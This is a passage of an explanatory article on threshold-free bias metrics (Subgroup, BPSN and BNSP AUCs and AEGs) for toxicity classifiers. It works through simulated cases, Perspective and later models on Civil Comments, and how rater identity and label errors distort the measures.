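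The name comes from the equality gap, which is the difference between the shares of toxic comments caught in the subgroup and in the background at one threshold. To average it over thresholds, Borkan and colleagues plot the share caught in the subgroup, *x*, against the share caught in the background, *y*, as the threshold moves, and measure the area between that curve and the diagonal:

$$\int_0^1 (y - x)\,dx$$

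The paper presents the integral as equivalent to counting pairs, but for toxic comments the two have opposite signs. In the example, the integral is -0.375, while counting pairs gives 0.375. The paper's simulated results use the pair count's sign, as does Jigsaw's notebook *metric heatmap example*, where positive values indicate a skew towards higher scores. Anyone who writes their own code can catch a reversed sign by testing a case with a known answer.

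A more consequential error is the paper's remark that an AEG of 0 implies that the subgroup and background scores have the same mean. It shows only that neither group's comments are more likely to score higher than the other's. Suppose the harmless background comments score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and two harmless subgroup comments score 0.05 and 0.9. One subgroup comment scores below all four background comments and the other scores above all four, so the negative AEG is 0, but the mean is 0.25 for the background and 0.475 for the subgroup. Conversely, subgroup scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85 have the same mean as the background, 0.25, but the negative AEG is -0.25 because three of the four subgroup comments score below every background comment.

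The difference matters because a few very high scores are what get harmless comments removed. In the first case, at a threshold of 0.8, the classifier flags half of the harmless subgroup comments and none of the background ones, but the AEG does not reflect this disparity.

Borkan and colleagues also prove that if the classifier catches equal shares of toxic comments at every threshold, the positive AEG is 0. But a positive AEG of 0 implies only that the shares are equal at some threshold, which may not be one any site would use.

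### Seven simulated classifiers

Borkan and colleagues simulated seven sets of scores, labelled A to G, to show what each measure can detect. The paper prints the AEGs in unlabelled pairs, but its discussion of case E shows that the positive AEG comes first. The table below puts the positive and negative AEGs in separate columns.

| Case | Subgroup scores compared with the background | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Negative AEG | Positive AEG |
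|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B | Much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | Much higher, with more toxic than harmless comments | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | Much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| E | Toxic ones lower, harmless ones higher | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.48 | -0.48 |
| F | More spread out, but still separable | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | -0.02 |
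| G | So spread out that toxic and harmless overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | -0.03 | 0.03 |

In case A, the classifier scores all comments about the group a little too high, but hardly any harmless comment scores higher than a toxic one. Only the AEGs clearly show the shift. If the BPSN AUC is 0.99, roughly one pair in a hundred is in the wrong order, so one threshold could not separate toxic from harmless comments perfectly, although Borkan and colleagues say it could. They think such a shift may be harmless, depending on how the classifier is used.

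The effect of a small score difference depends on the site's threshold, which the three AUCs don't take into account. If the harmless subgroup scores in the 13-comment example were 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, every toxic comment would outscore every harmless one, and all three AUCs would be a perfect 1. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag every harmless comment that mentions the group.

The larger shift in case B lowers the BPSN AUC to 0.76 and raises both AEGs to their maximum, where they stay however much worse the bias becomes. In the 13-comment example, the harmless subgroup comments score 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, and the negative AEG is 0.5. The negative AEG would still be 0.5 if those comments all scored 0.45 or all scored 0.99, but the BPSN AUC would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The AEGs are therefore good for detecting small shifts, but the BPSN and BNSP AUCs are better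 for measuring the size of large ones.

Case C repeats case B with a different mix of toxic and harmless comments in the subgroup. Every value stays the same, whereas Pinned AUC would have changed. In case D, the reverse of B, comments about the group score too low, so the BNSP AUC falls and the AEGs turn negative.

Cases E and G have almost the same Subgroup AUC for different reasons. In E, the classifier gives all comments about the group middling scores, so the toxic ones score lower than other toxic comments and the harmless ones score higher than other harmless comments. The AEGs are therefore large and have opposite signs. In G, the scores are scattered but centred in the right places, so the AEGs are close to 0. A developer who looked only at the Subgroup AUC could not tell these two problems apart.

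None of the measures detects case F, in which the subgroup's scores are more spread out but toxic and harmless comments remain separated. The wider spread could still affect which comments a site flags. Suppose two harmless background comments score 0.2 and 0.3, and two harmless subgroup comments score 0.1 and 0.4. The negative AEG is 0, but a threshold of 0.35 flags half of the harmless subgroup comments and none of the harmless background comments. Borkan and colleagues recommend more sensitive measures for anyone who considers this a problem.

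Wider spread can also lower the BPSN AUC without any general upward shift. Conversation AI's slides summarise the measure as one that detects whether a model "systematically scores comments from the subgroup higher", but a formula from Kallus and Zhou shows why that reading is too narrow. If the scores in each set follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

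$$\text{BPSN AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{B^+} - \mu_{S^-}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{B^+}^2 + \sigma_{S^-}^2}}\right)$$

The BPSN AUC can fall because harmless subgroup comments score higher on average or because their scores are more spread out. Suppose toxic background comments average 0.8 and harmless subgroup comments average 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The BPSN AUC is 0.98. If the standard deviation of the harmless subgroup comments grows to 0.3 and their average stays at 0.5, the BPSN AUC falls to 0.83. Raising their average to about 0.67 instead would have the same effect. These figures are approximate because they assume normally distributed scores, while real scores stop at 0 and 1. The negative AEG can help to separate the two explanations, because extra spread around the same centre leaves it near 0.

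### The measures on a real classifier

Borkan and colleagues also applied the five measures to two versions of Perspective's toxicity model, using the template sentences from 2018. Here are their results for three of the 50 terms, with the AEGs rounded to two decimals:

| Term | Model | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Negative AEG | Positive AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | TOXICITY@1 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
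| gay | TOXICITY@6 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| bisexual | TOXICITY@1 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| bisexual | TOXICITY@6 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.41 | -0.05 |
| straight | TOXICITY@1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | -0.26 | -0.18 |
| straight | TOXICITY@6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 | -0.17 | -0.21 |

In the first row, the BPSN AUC is the only one of the three AUCs for "gay" that is low. This problem was hard to see from the pinned AUC, which was still fairly high at 0.87. The correction in TOXICITY@6 raised the BPSN AUC from 0.57 to 0.84.

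The negative AEG hardly changed. Its value of 0.47 means that harmless sentences with "gay" still outscored other harmless sentences in 97 percent of pairs. The later model had lowered their scores enough to put them below many toxic sentences, but not enough to mix them with the other harmless ones. For "bisexual", the BPSN AUC improved slightly while the negative AEG got worse. Reporting only the AUCs would make the bias on that word look practically solved.

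The result for "straight" shows how one group's values can depend on another's. Its BNSP AUC of 0.94 suggests that TOXICITY@1 missed some toxic sentences about straight people, but high scores for harmless sentences about other groups could also lower the value. The background contains the sentences with the other 49 terms, including "gay", "homosexual" and "lesbian", whose harmless sentences scored very high. Those three terms supply about 6 percent of the harmless background, so they would account for the entire shortfall from 1 if their harmless sentences outscored every toxic sentence with "straight". This is probably only part of the explanation, because sentences with "straight" also scored lower than average, as the negative AEGs show.

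### What it means to depend only on order

The mix of toxic and harmless comments has no systematic effect on the measures, as cases B and C show, but small sets make the estimates noisy. Google's tutorial leaves out identities mentioned in fewer than 100 comments, but the total is a poor guide to how reliable each measure is. If 10 percent of 100 subgroup comments are toxic, the BPSN AUC uses the 90 harmless ones, while the Subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC depend on only ten toxic ones. Kallus and Zhou note that standard confidence intervals for AUCs also work for cross-group comparisons.

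A strictly increasing transformation of the scores preserves their order, so it doesn't change an AUC, as *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes. It doesn't change the AEGs either. The measures can therefore be used to compare classifiers with different score scales, but they don't reflect some changes that every site would notice. If each score in the example were replaced with its square, all five measures would keep their values. But at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag one of the three harmless subgroup comments instead of all three, and it would miss two of the four toxic background comments instead of none.

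The transformation has to be the same for all comments. If it applies only to comments about one group, the Subgroup AUC still doesn't change, but the BPSN and BNSP AUCs do. Kallus and Zhou corrected their COMPAS model this way, adjusting one group's scores without changing the order within the group. The two cross-group AUCs went from 0.604 and 0.813 to 0.724 and 0.716, and the overall AUC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730. Kallus and Zhou are not sure that such adjustments are appropriate, partly because the adjustments treat people differently by group.

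Good values on a threshold-free measure do not guarantee fairness at any particular threshold, where groups can still differ widely. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) illustrates this with a simulated bank that lends to people whose credit score exceeds a threshold. Creditworthy people from two groups are equally likely to outscore someone who will not repay, which corresponds to equal BNSP AUCs. Yet at a threshold of 0.85, the bank turns away 30 percent of creditworthy people in one group and 60 percent in the other. These rejection rates match only at a threshold of 0.72, where the bank would also lend to about a quarter of the people who will not repay.

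Vogel and colleagues show that the AUC comparisons and the AEGs belong to one family of conditions. All of these conditions hold if comments with the same label have identical score distributions in both groups, but they can also hold when the distributions differ. In one experiment on COMPAS data, they trained a model with a penalty for unequal BPSN AUCs between African-American defendants and others. The two AUCs became very similar, but among the top 25 percent of scores, where a court might set its threshold for denying bail, slightly more of the errors still fell on African-Americans who had not reoffended. They therefore propose equalising the error rates at several chosen points within the range of thresholds people will actually use.

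In practice, a site with a comment section should report each group's false positive and false negative rates at the threshold it uses, alongside the five measures. Borkan and colleagues leave the choice of thresholds that minimise bias to future work.

### Harder comments or a reaction to the word?

On real comments, a low BPSN AUC has at least two possible explanations. The classifier may react to the identity word, as TOXICITY@1 did to "gay", or the harmless comments that mention the group may be harder to classify for other reasons. People who mention gay people in a news forum are often arguing about marriage law or religion, and they may be angry, quote an insult to condemn it, or come close to insulting someone. A classifier might score those comments high even if the identity word were removed.

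Suppose the three harmless subgroup comments in the example all come from a heated argument about gay marriage. Deleting the word "gay" lowers their scores from 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 to 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 with one classifier, but doesn't change them with another. Both classifiers have a BPSN AUC of 0.75, even though only the first one's scores depend on the word. Adding harmless training examples with "gay" might fix the first classifier, while the second would need to get better at scoring heated arguments.

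The template sentences largely rule out the second explanation, but real comments do not, and Borkan and colleagues found that the same model got different values on templates, on short comments and on all comments. For example, the BPSN AUC of TOXICITY@1 for "black" was 0.99 on the templates, yet comments about black people were among those with the strongest skew towards toxicity in the real data. The model may react to the word only in contexts that the templates lack, or real discussions that mention black people may be harder to judge, and the measures can't show which explanation is right.

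Easy comments can also hide a classifier's reaction to the identity term. If the toxic comments in the background are mostly crude insults that score above 0.9, a classifier could add 0.3 to the score of every harmless comment that mentions the group and still have a BPSN AUC of 1. A high value is evidence that the classifier orders these comments well, but the negative AEG may still show the shift.

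A low BPSN AUC still matters. Someone whose harmless comment is removed has the same complaint whether the identity term or the tone raised its score, and equality of odds concerns error rates regardless of their cause. But showing that the classifier penalises the identity term itself requires other evidence, such as a token-swap test.

### When the classifier only answers yes or no

The measures need scores. If a classifier returns only "toxic" or "not toxic", or someone cuts its scores at a threshold before computing the AUC, most of the information about order disappears. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, works out what remains. Let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, and TNR the true negative rate, the share of non-toxic comments that it leaves alone. A pair is in the right order only if the classifier flags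 the toxic comment and not the other one, which has a probability of TPR × TNR. If it flags both or neither, the pair is a tie and counts half. Adding the two parts gives:

$$AUC = TPR \times TNR + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[TPR(1-TNR) + (1-TPR)\,TNR\big] = \frac{TPR + TNR}{2}$$

The BPSN AUC takes its true positive rate from the background and its true negative rate from the subgroup. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier in the example flags every toxic background comment and every harmless subgroup comment. The rates are therefore 1 and 0, and the BPSN AUC is their average, 0.5. The AEGs similarly simplify to half the difference between the shares of subgroup and background comments that are flagged.

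| Measure | From the scores | From verdicts at 0.5 | From verdicts at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| BNSP AUC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Negative AEG | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Positive AEG | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |

The values now depend on the threshold, which the measures were supposed to avoid. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier appears unable to tell toxic comments from harmless ones within the subgroup, and at 0.8 it appears to separate them perfectly. Reporting the error rates themselves would be clearer, since an average of two rates does not show which of them is low.

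The AUC of verdicts also depends heavily on how ties are counted. If a tie counts as 0 instead of one half, the AUC equals TPR × TNR, and the BPSN AUC at a threshold of 0.5 drops to 0. Muschelli ran one small dataset through several statistics programs. Most counted ties as one half and returned 0.604, but in Stata one command returned 0.364 and another returned 0.604.

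## What did these metrics find on real comments, and how far can the labels be trusted?

Template sentences are short, and their labels are undisputed. Real comments are rarely like that, so Borkan and colleagues released a large set of them together with their five measures. Perspective's models did worse on these comments than on the templates, and the correction that had worked well on the templates helped much less. Researchers still use the dataset, and *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a paper on auditing how classifiers treat subpopulations, groups comments by its identity labels. However, each comment's toxicity label depends on the judgments of a few crowd workers.

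### The Civil Comments data

The comments come from Civil Comments, a news-site commenting platform that shut down in 2017, according to Perspective API's website. Crowd workers rated the toxicity of all 1,804,875 comments. For about 450,000 of them (Conversation AI's slides give about 360,000), workers also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from lists covering 24 identities in all. Some of these comments were included because earlier models had flagged them as likely to mention an identity, so that workers would see such content often.

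The dataset stores each answer as the share of workers who gave it. Google's tutorial converts these shares to yes-or-no labels using a threshold of 0.5, so a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and as mentioning Muslims if at least half of the workers who checked saw a reference to Muslims.

| Comments that mention | Number | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual people | 10,997 | 28.38% |
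| heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.77% |
| transgender people | 2,499 | 21.29% |
| men | 44,484 | 15.03% |
| women | 53,429 | 13.68% |
| (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.00% |

The set contains about 3,100 toxic and 7,900 harmless comments about homosexual people, so all five measures can be calculated. The shares of toxic comments also differ from those on Wikipedia, where roughly 6 percent of comments with the word "heterosexual" were toxic. People who mention heterosexuality under a news article are probably often arguing about homosexuality.

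### Perspective's correction on templates and on real comments

On the templates, the correction from TOXICITY@1 to TOXICITY@6 looks like a success. These are the three terms with the lowest BPSN AUCs for TOXICITY@1, with "gay" repeated for comparison:

| Term | BPSN AUC, TOXICITY@1 | BPSN AUC, TOXICITY@6 | Negative AEG, TOXICITY@1 | Negative AEG, TOXICITY@6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
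| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

A value of 0.43 means that a harmless sentence with "homosexual" was more likely than not to get a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about someone else. The correction removed most of these wrong orderings. The negative AEGs hardly changed for any of the three.

On real comments, Borkan and colleagues found lower metric values for both models and more variation between groups. On the templates, every term had a Subgroup AUC of at least 0.98, so the models could tell toxic from harmless sentences about any one group. On real comments, both the Subgroup AUC and the BPSN AUC were low. Harmless comments about a group tended to score higher than other harmless comments, while toxic comments about it tended to score lower than other toxic comments.

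The paper summarises this as a skew towards toxicity, but that describes only the harmless comments. The whole pattern is closer to simulated case E, in which the classifier gives all comments about a group middling scores. This could be because hostile comments about a group under a news article often lack the swear words and crude insults that a classifier detects most easily.

Borkan and colleagues say that the terms with the worst template results match the groups with the worst results on real comments, which is true of gay people but less so of other groups. One exception is "black", whose template results looked nearly perfect. Another is "jewish", which isn't among the 20 worst terms the paper lists, although real comments about Jewish people showed some of the most bias. "Male" is on that list, although real comments about men showed some of the least. Template results are therefore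 a poor guide to which groups will face biased scoring on a real site, except when a word affects the score very strongly.

The correction helped mainly with comments of fewer than 100 characters. With TOXICITY@1, the scores of harmless and toxic short comments about homosexual people overlapped almost completely, and both overlapped with the scores of toxic comments about other things. TOXICITY@6 scored the harmless ones somewhat lower. Across comments of all lengths, the two models differed much less.

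This is because identity terms in the training data were most over-represented in short toxic comments, so the team had added most of its extra harmless passages at short lengths. Longer comments had less bias to remove, but Borkan and colleagues also think the correction may not have carried over to them. The classifier did not improve on comments about black and Asian people, even short ones, and the team had added no passages for those groups. This supports the idea that the passages caused the improvement elsewhere. It also means the method helps only the groups that developers think to add passages for.

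### The same weakness in newer classifiers

Later models trained on Civil Comments show much the same pattern. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 of the comments and tested it on 20,000 others, where its overall AUC was 0.940. The results for six of the eight groups are below. A dash means the group had too few toxic comments for a stable BNSP AUC.

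| Group | Comments | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | 146 | 0.756 | 0.764 | – |
| white | 276 | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.948 |
| gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.848 | 0.801 | – |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.868 | 0.823 | – |
| female | 566 | 0.902 | 0.880 | 0.954 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.933 | 0.912 | 0.951 |

Comments about white people do almost as badly as those about black people. This is hard to explain by a history of insults in the training data, but easier if both groups come up mainly in arguments about race. *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (2021), which tested other models on the same data, also found the most bias for "black" and "homosexual", followed by "white". However, it interprets the gap between the BPSN and BNSP AUCs to mean that the models score these groups' comments too low, the opposite of what Surana found. Its models may behave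 that way, or the paper may have mixed up the two abbreviations, which are easy to confuse.

Surana then trained a second model, giving more weight to examples from rare groups. The BPSN AUC rose from 0.780 to 0.884 for comments about white people and from 0.801 to 0.917 for those about gay people. The BNSP AUC for comments about white people fell from 0.948 to 0.830, and the Subgroup AUCs did not change. The new model mostly lowered the scores of comments about these groups relative to other comments, and was no better at distinguishing toxic comments about a group from harmless ones.

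The second model also had a new problem that the improved BPSN AUC didn't show. The average score for harmless comments about white people fell from 0.214 with the first model to 0.129 with the second, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5 to 10.4 percent. These percentages fit a total of 183 harmless comments, in which case a site that deleted everything above 0.9 would have deleted one of them with the first model and 19 with the second. The BPSN AUC still rose because it averages over all the harmless comments, and most of them scored lower.

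Researchers have applied the three AUCs to large language models too. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) tested Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 of the comments after showing it 20 examples of the task. The BPSN AUC was low for comments about Muslims. The BNSP AUC was low for comments about atheists, so Gopher tended to underrate abuse of that group. In 2026, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* used the measures on 4,141 comments to test language models whose weights are stored at reduced precision, and *Bi-Attention HateXplain* used the same measures to test a hate speech classifier.

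These results are hard to compare in detail, partly because the subgroups differ. The Gopher paper put a comment in a subgroup if its identity score was above zero, so it was enough for one worker to see a reference to Muslims, while Surana required half of the workers to see one.

### Who decides that a comment is toxic?

Surana lists some harmless comments about white people that the first model scored too high. One contains the phrase "the Nazi scum in Charlottesville" and scored 0.88. This counts as a mistake because raters labelled the comment "not toxic", but many readers would call the phrase rude, whatever they think of its target. The score may fit a literal reading of the definition of toxicity better than the raters' label does.

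Some labels are also close to a coin toss. The dataset's first training example, as shown on Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* page, had only four toxicity raters. Suppose 40 percent of all possible raters would call some comment toxic. The label should be "not toxic", but if four raters are drawn at random, the chance that at least two of them call it toxic is:

$$1 - 0.6^4 - 4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6^3 \approx 0.52$$

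With ten raters, the chance of a wrong label would be about 37 percent. For a comment that only 10 percent of people would call toxic, the chance is about 5 percent even with four raters. These errors are more common in borderline comments, so if comments about identity groups are more often borderline, their labels will be wrong more often.

Adding raters would not help if the wrong people are rating. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of American crowd workers rate the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. The workers in one pool identify as African American, those in another identify as LGBTQ, and those in a control pool identify as neither. A third of the comments were labelled as mentioning neither identity, and the other two thirds were about the two groups. Each pool gave every comment five ratings, for a total of 382,500.

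On average, the pools hardly differed. The control pool's odds of rating a comment as toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, a small but statistically significant difference. The control pool did not differ significantly from the African American pool. The pools could still disagree sharply on individual comments, but these disagreements went in both directions and largely cancelled out in the average. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, while none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another comment, which calls homosexuality a deviation from normal human behaviour, was rated toxic by all the LGBTQ raters and no control raters.

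Each specialised pool's mean rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12 percent of comments. Of these comments, 71 percent mention an identity, compared with about 49 percent of the comments on which the pools agree. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for having group members rate comments about their group.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study did not compare two control pools with each other. If the ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the mean ratings from two sets of five raters from the same population will differ by a point or more roughly 11 percent of the time. Comments about identities might also divide raters regardless of the raters' own identities. The examples suggest that raters' identities do matter, but Goyal and colleagues chose them from the 100 comments with the largest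 differences.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, with other factors held constant. Goyal and colleagues' data imply a ratio of only 1.04. Their raters may have differed less because they had to get at least 75 percent of a set of screening questions right, with explanations of their mistakes, which would push all three pools towards one standard. *Designing Toxic Content Classification* also found that only half of its participants agreed when Perspective rated content as 90 percent likely to be toxic.

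Toxicity labels vary with raters' attitudes as well as their identity. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two studies in which politically diverse participants answered questions about their beliefs and rated posts. One study had 173 participants and about 600 posts. Participants who were more conservative or scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Such a rater's labels can therefore both miss abuse of Black people and mistake a dialect for abuse.

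### What a wrong label does to each measure

A wrong label moves a comment from one of the four sets to another, and the effect depends on whether the classifier made the same mistake. Take the earlier example of 13 comments, in which the harmless subgroup comments score 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 and the toxic ones 0.85 and 0.95. Suppose the raters get one label wrong:

| Measure | Correct labels | Harmless comment at 0.75 labelled toxic | Toxic comment at 0.95 labelled harmless |
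|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.56 |
| BNSP AUC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Negative AEG | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positive AEG | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second column of results, the raters label a harmless comment toxic, and the classifier also scores it too high. The label removes the comment from the harmless set and raises the BPSN AUC, so the classifier gets a better result for sharing the raters' prejudice. In the last column, the raters miss an insult that the classifier catches, which makes the classifier look more biased than it is. The BNSP AUC doesn't change here because every subgroup comment scores higher than every harmless background comment. It would fall if raters called a harmless comment toxic and the classifier correctly gave it a low score.

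Errors that the classifier does not share can make even an unbiased one look bad. Let *α* be the share of the subgroup's supposedly harmless comments that are really toxic, and assume that the classifier scores toxic comments about the group like any others. A toxic background comment outscores one of these mislabelled comments half the time, so:

$$\text{measured BPSN AUC} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{true BPSN AUC} + \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

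If 10 percent of the labels in the harmless set are wrong, a perfect classifier gets an AUC of 0.95. Label errors lower the Subgroup AUC more because both of its sets come from the subgroup. If 10 percent of the labels in each set are wrong, it drops to 0.90.

The formula also gives an idea of how much of a gap label errors can explain. Surana's first model had a BPSN AUC of 0.780 for comments about white people and an overall AUC of 0.940. For label errors to explain the whole gap, about 36 percent of the comments about white people labelled harmless would have to be toxic. Even if every mislabelled comment outscored every toxic background comment, the figure would still be 17 percent. That many errors of one kind seem unlikely, so most of the gap probably comes from the classifier.

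No such calculation is possible for errors that the classifier and the raters share. These are the bigger worry, because developers usually train and test on labels from the same kind of raters. A model can learn the raters' prejudices from the training labels, and the test labels will then count its prejudiced scores as correct. To limit the effect of unreliable labels, Borkan and colleagues had many people rate each comment and also reported the template results. But more ratings from the same pool cannot correct an error that most of the pool makes.

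Goyal and colleagues trained a model on each pool's labels, and the results show how much depends on who labels the test set. These are the overall AUCs on three test sets, one of which is HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate speech detectors:

| Test set | Control pool's model | LGBTQ pool's model | African American pool's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
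| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The LGBTQ pool's model is the best of the three on the first two sets and the worst on Civil Comments, which ordinary crowd workers labelled. It may really be worse at judging news comments, or it may have learned a standard that those workers didn't share. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the models now ranked best might rank lower if members of the affected groups relabelled the data.

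The choice of raters also changes the bias measures. On the template sentences, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.96 for the model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels and 0.54 for the model trained on the African American pool's labels. For "queer" it was 0.90 and 0.56, and for "gay" 0.89 and 0.81. All the models learned from the same comments, so the labels probably explain the differences, although with only one model per pool, some of the difference could be chance.

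With a test set labeled by several pools of raters, a developer can compute each measure once per pool. Goyal and colleagues published all their ratings, so this is possible for their 25,500 comments. *ModelCitizens* (2025) has 6,822 posts about eight groups, with ratings from people inside and outside the group that each post targets. Its posts come from the Toxigen dataset, and a language model wrote the surrounding conversations, so it is less like a real comment section than Civil Comments is. If a classifier's BPSN AUC is low with one pool's labels and high with another's, the developer at least knows that the result depends on who labeled the comments.

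### Comments that nobody checked for identities

About three quarters of the comments in Civil Comments have no identity labels. In the first training example on Hugging Face's page, for instance, all 24 identity fields are empty and the number of identity annotators is 0. Google's tutorial converts every empty field to "false", which puts these comments in the background even if they are about gay people.

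Surana seems to have done the same. The test set has 20,000 comments, 18,217 of them in the background, which is far more than anyone can have checked.

Unchecked comments do not affect the Subgroup AUC, which uses only comments with a positive identity label. The BPSN AUC becomes a mixture. If *γ* is the share of the toxic background comments that really mention the group, and they resemble the toxic comments already in the subgroup, then:

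$$\text{measured BPSN AUC} = (1-\gamma)\,\text{true BPSN AUC} + \gamma\,\text{Subgroup AUC}$$

About 2.4 percent of the 450,000 checked comments mention homosexual people. If the same were true of the 1.35 million unchecked comments, about 33,000 of those would too, three times as many as the subgroup contains. If they were toxic at the same rate as the subgroup, they would make up roughly 6.7 percent of the toxic background comments. A true BPSN AUC of 0.57 and a Subgroup AUC of 1.0 would then give a measured BPSN AUC of 0.60. The real error is probably smaller, because models selected some of the checked comments for their identity content, so the unchecked comments should mention identities less often. Counting unchecked comments as background is careless, but it hides only a little of the bias.

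Research code from the Community Data Science Collective instead drops all the unchecked comments, keeping only those with at least one identity annotator. This makes the subgroups cleaner but changes the background, because the way comments were selected for checking over-represents those about other identities. The BPSN AUC would then compare harmless comments about Muslims with a set of toxic comments in which attacks on other groups are more common and ordinary insults rarer. If the classifier recognises such attacks less reliably, the BPSN AUC will fall even though the classifier treats comments about Muslims the same way. Results from the two approaches are therefore not directly comparable.

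### Human labels or keywords

Keyword matching leaves no comment unlabeled, since a program can search every comment for "gay" or "Muslim". It also makes it practical to measure more subgroups. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) computed all five measures for 120 subgroups, each defined by one term, whereas the Civil Comments workers had 24 identities to choose from.

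A list of identity terms misses comments that discuss a group without naming it. Borkan and colleagues give the examples of "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god". Keywords also match comments that use identity terms in other senses, such as "black coffee" or "straight answers". The paper leaves it to later research to measure how much human labels improve on keywords.

Keywords and human labels also measure slightly different things. The BPSN AUC is an average over the subgroup's harmless comments, so in a human-labelled group, comments with other wording can mask a large effect of one word. Suppose half of the harmless comments about gay people contain "gay" and have a BPSN AUC of 0.6, while the other half use different wording and have 0.95. The whole group gets about 0.78. Selecting comments by keyword would isolate the effect of "gay", while human labels come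 closer to measuring how the classifier treats the topic. A developer who has identity labels can measure both by splitting the labelled group according to the words its comments use.

### Bias against an author's dialect

Neither method identifies comments written *by* members of a group. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that features of African American English correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in that dialect or by people who identified as African American. In Civil Comments, comments in the dialect that don't mention black people would count as background for the "black" subgroup, so a high false positive rate on them would not lower that subgroup's BPSN AUC.

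A newer model shows similar differences. *How AI Fails* (2025) ran the public model toxic-bert on 10,000 texts in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the first set and 0.148 for the second. On a separate score for identity-based hate, the averages were 0.046 and 0.005.

These averages cannot show how much of the difference is bias, because the comparison uses no toxicity labels. The obscenity scores were also more than twice as high for the texts in African American English, at 0.186 against 0.077. The model may be misreading the dialect, or that set may contain more swearing. The five measures could help separate these explanations, because their formulas also work for subgroups that aren't based on what a comment mentions. A researcher could treat the texts in African American English as the subgroup and compare its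 harmless texts with harmless texts outside it.

That only works if the labels can be trusted, and there is direct evidence that they can't be for dialect. If raters call harmless texts in African American English toxic and the classifier agrees, those texts are counted as toxic and the BPSN AUC no longer shows the bias. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was in this dialect. Garg, Masud and colleagues warn that although information about the speaker helps careful annotators recognise that a seemingly offensive word is harmless in context, it may lead prejudiced ones to label the speaker's comments as hateful.

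## How does a generalised mean turn many AUCs into one score, and what does it hide?

Three AUCs for each of nine identities make 27 numbers, and one classifier rarely beats another on all of them. Borkan and colleagues did not propose a way to combine them. They warned that bias can vary so much between groups that single metrics "are likely to obfuscate essential information". But in 2019, the year their paper appeared, Jigsaw ran a competition on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning contests, and needed a single number to rank the entries. It used a generalised mean, a kind of average that gives low values extra weight. Researchers still use it, although a classifier can get an excellent final score while doing badly on one group.

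### The competition's formula

Entrants trained their models on Civil Comments. TensorFlow's catalogue page for the data, *jigsaw unintended bias*, lists two test sets of 97,320 comments each, one for the public leaderboard and one for the private. The score covered nine of the 24 identities: men, women, gay or lesbian people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, black people, white people, and people with a psychiatric or mental illness.

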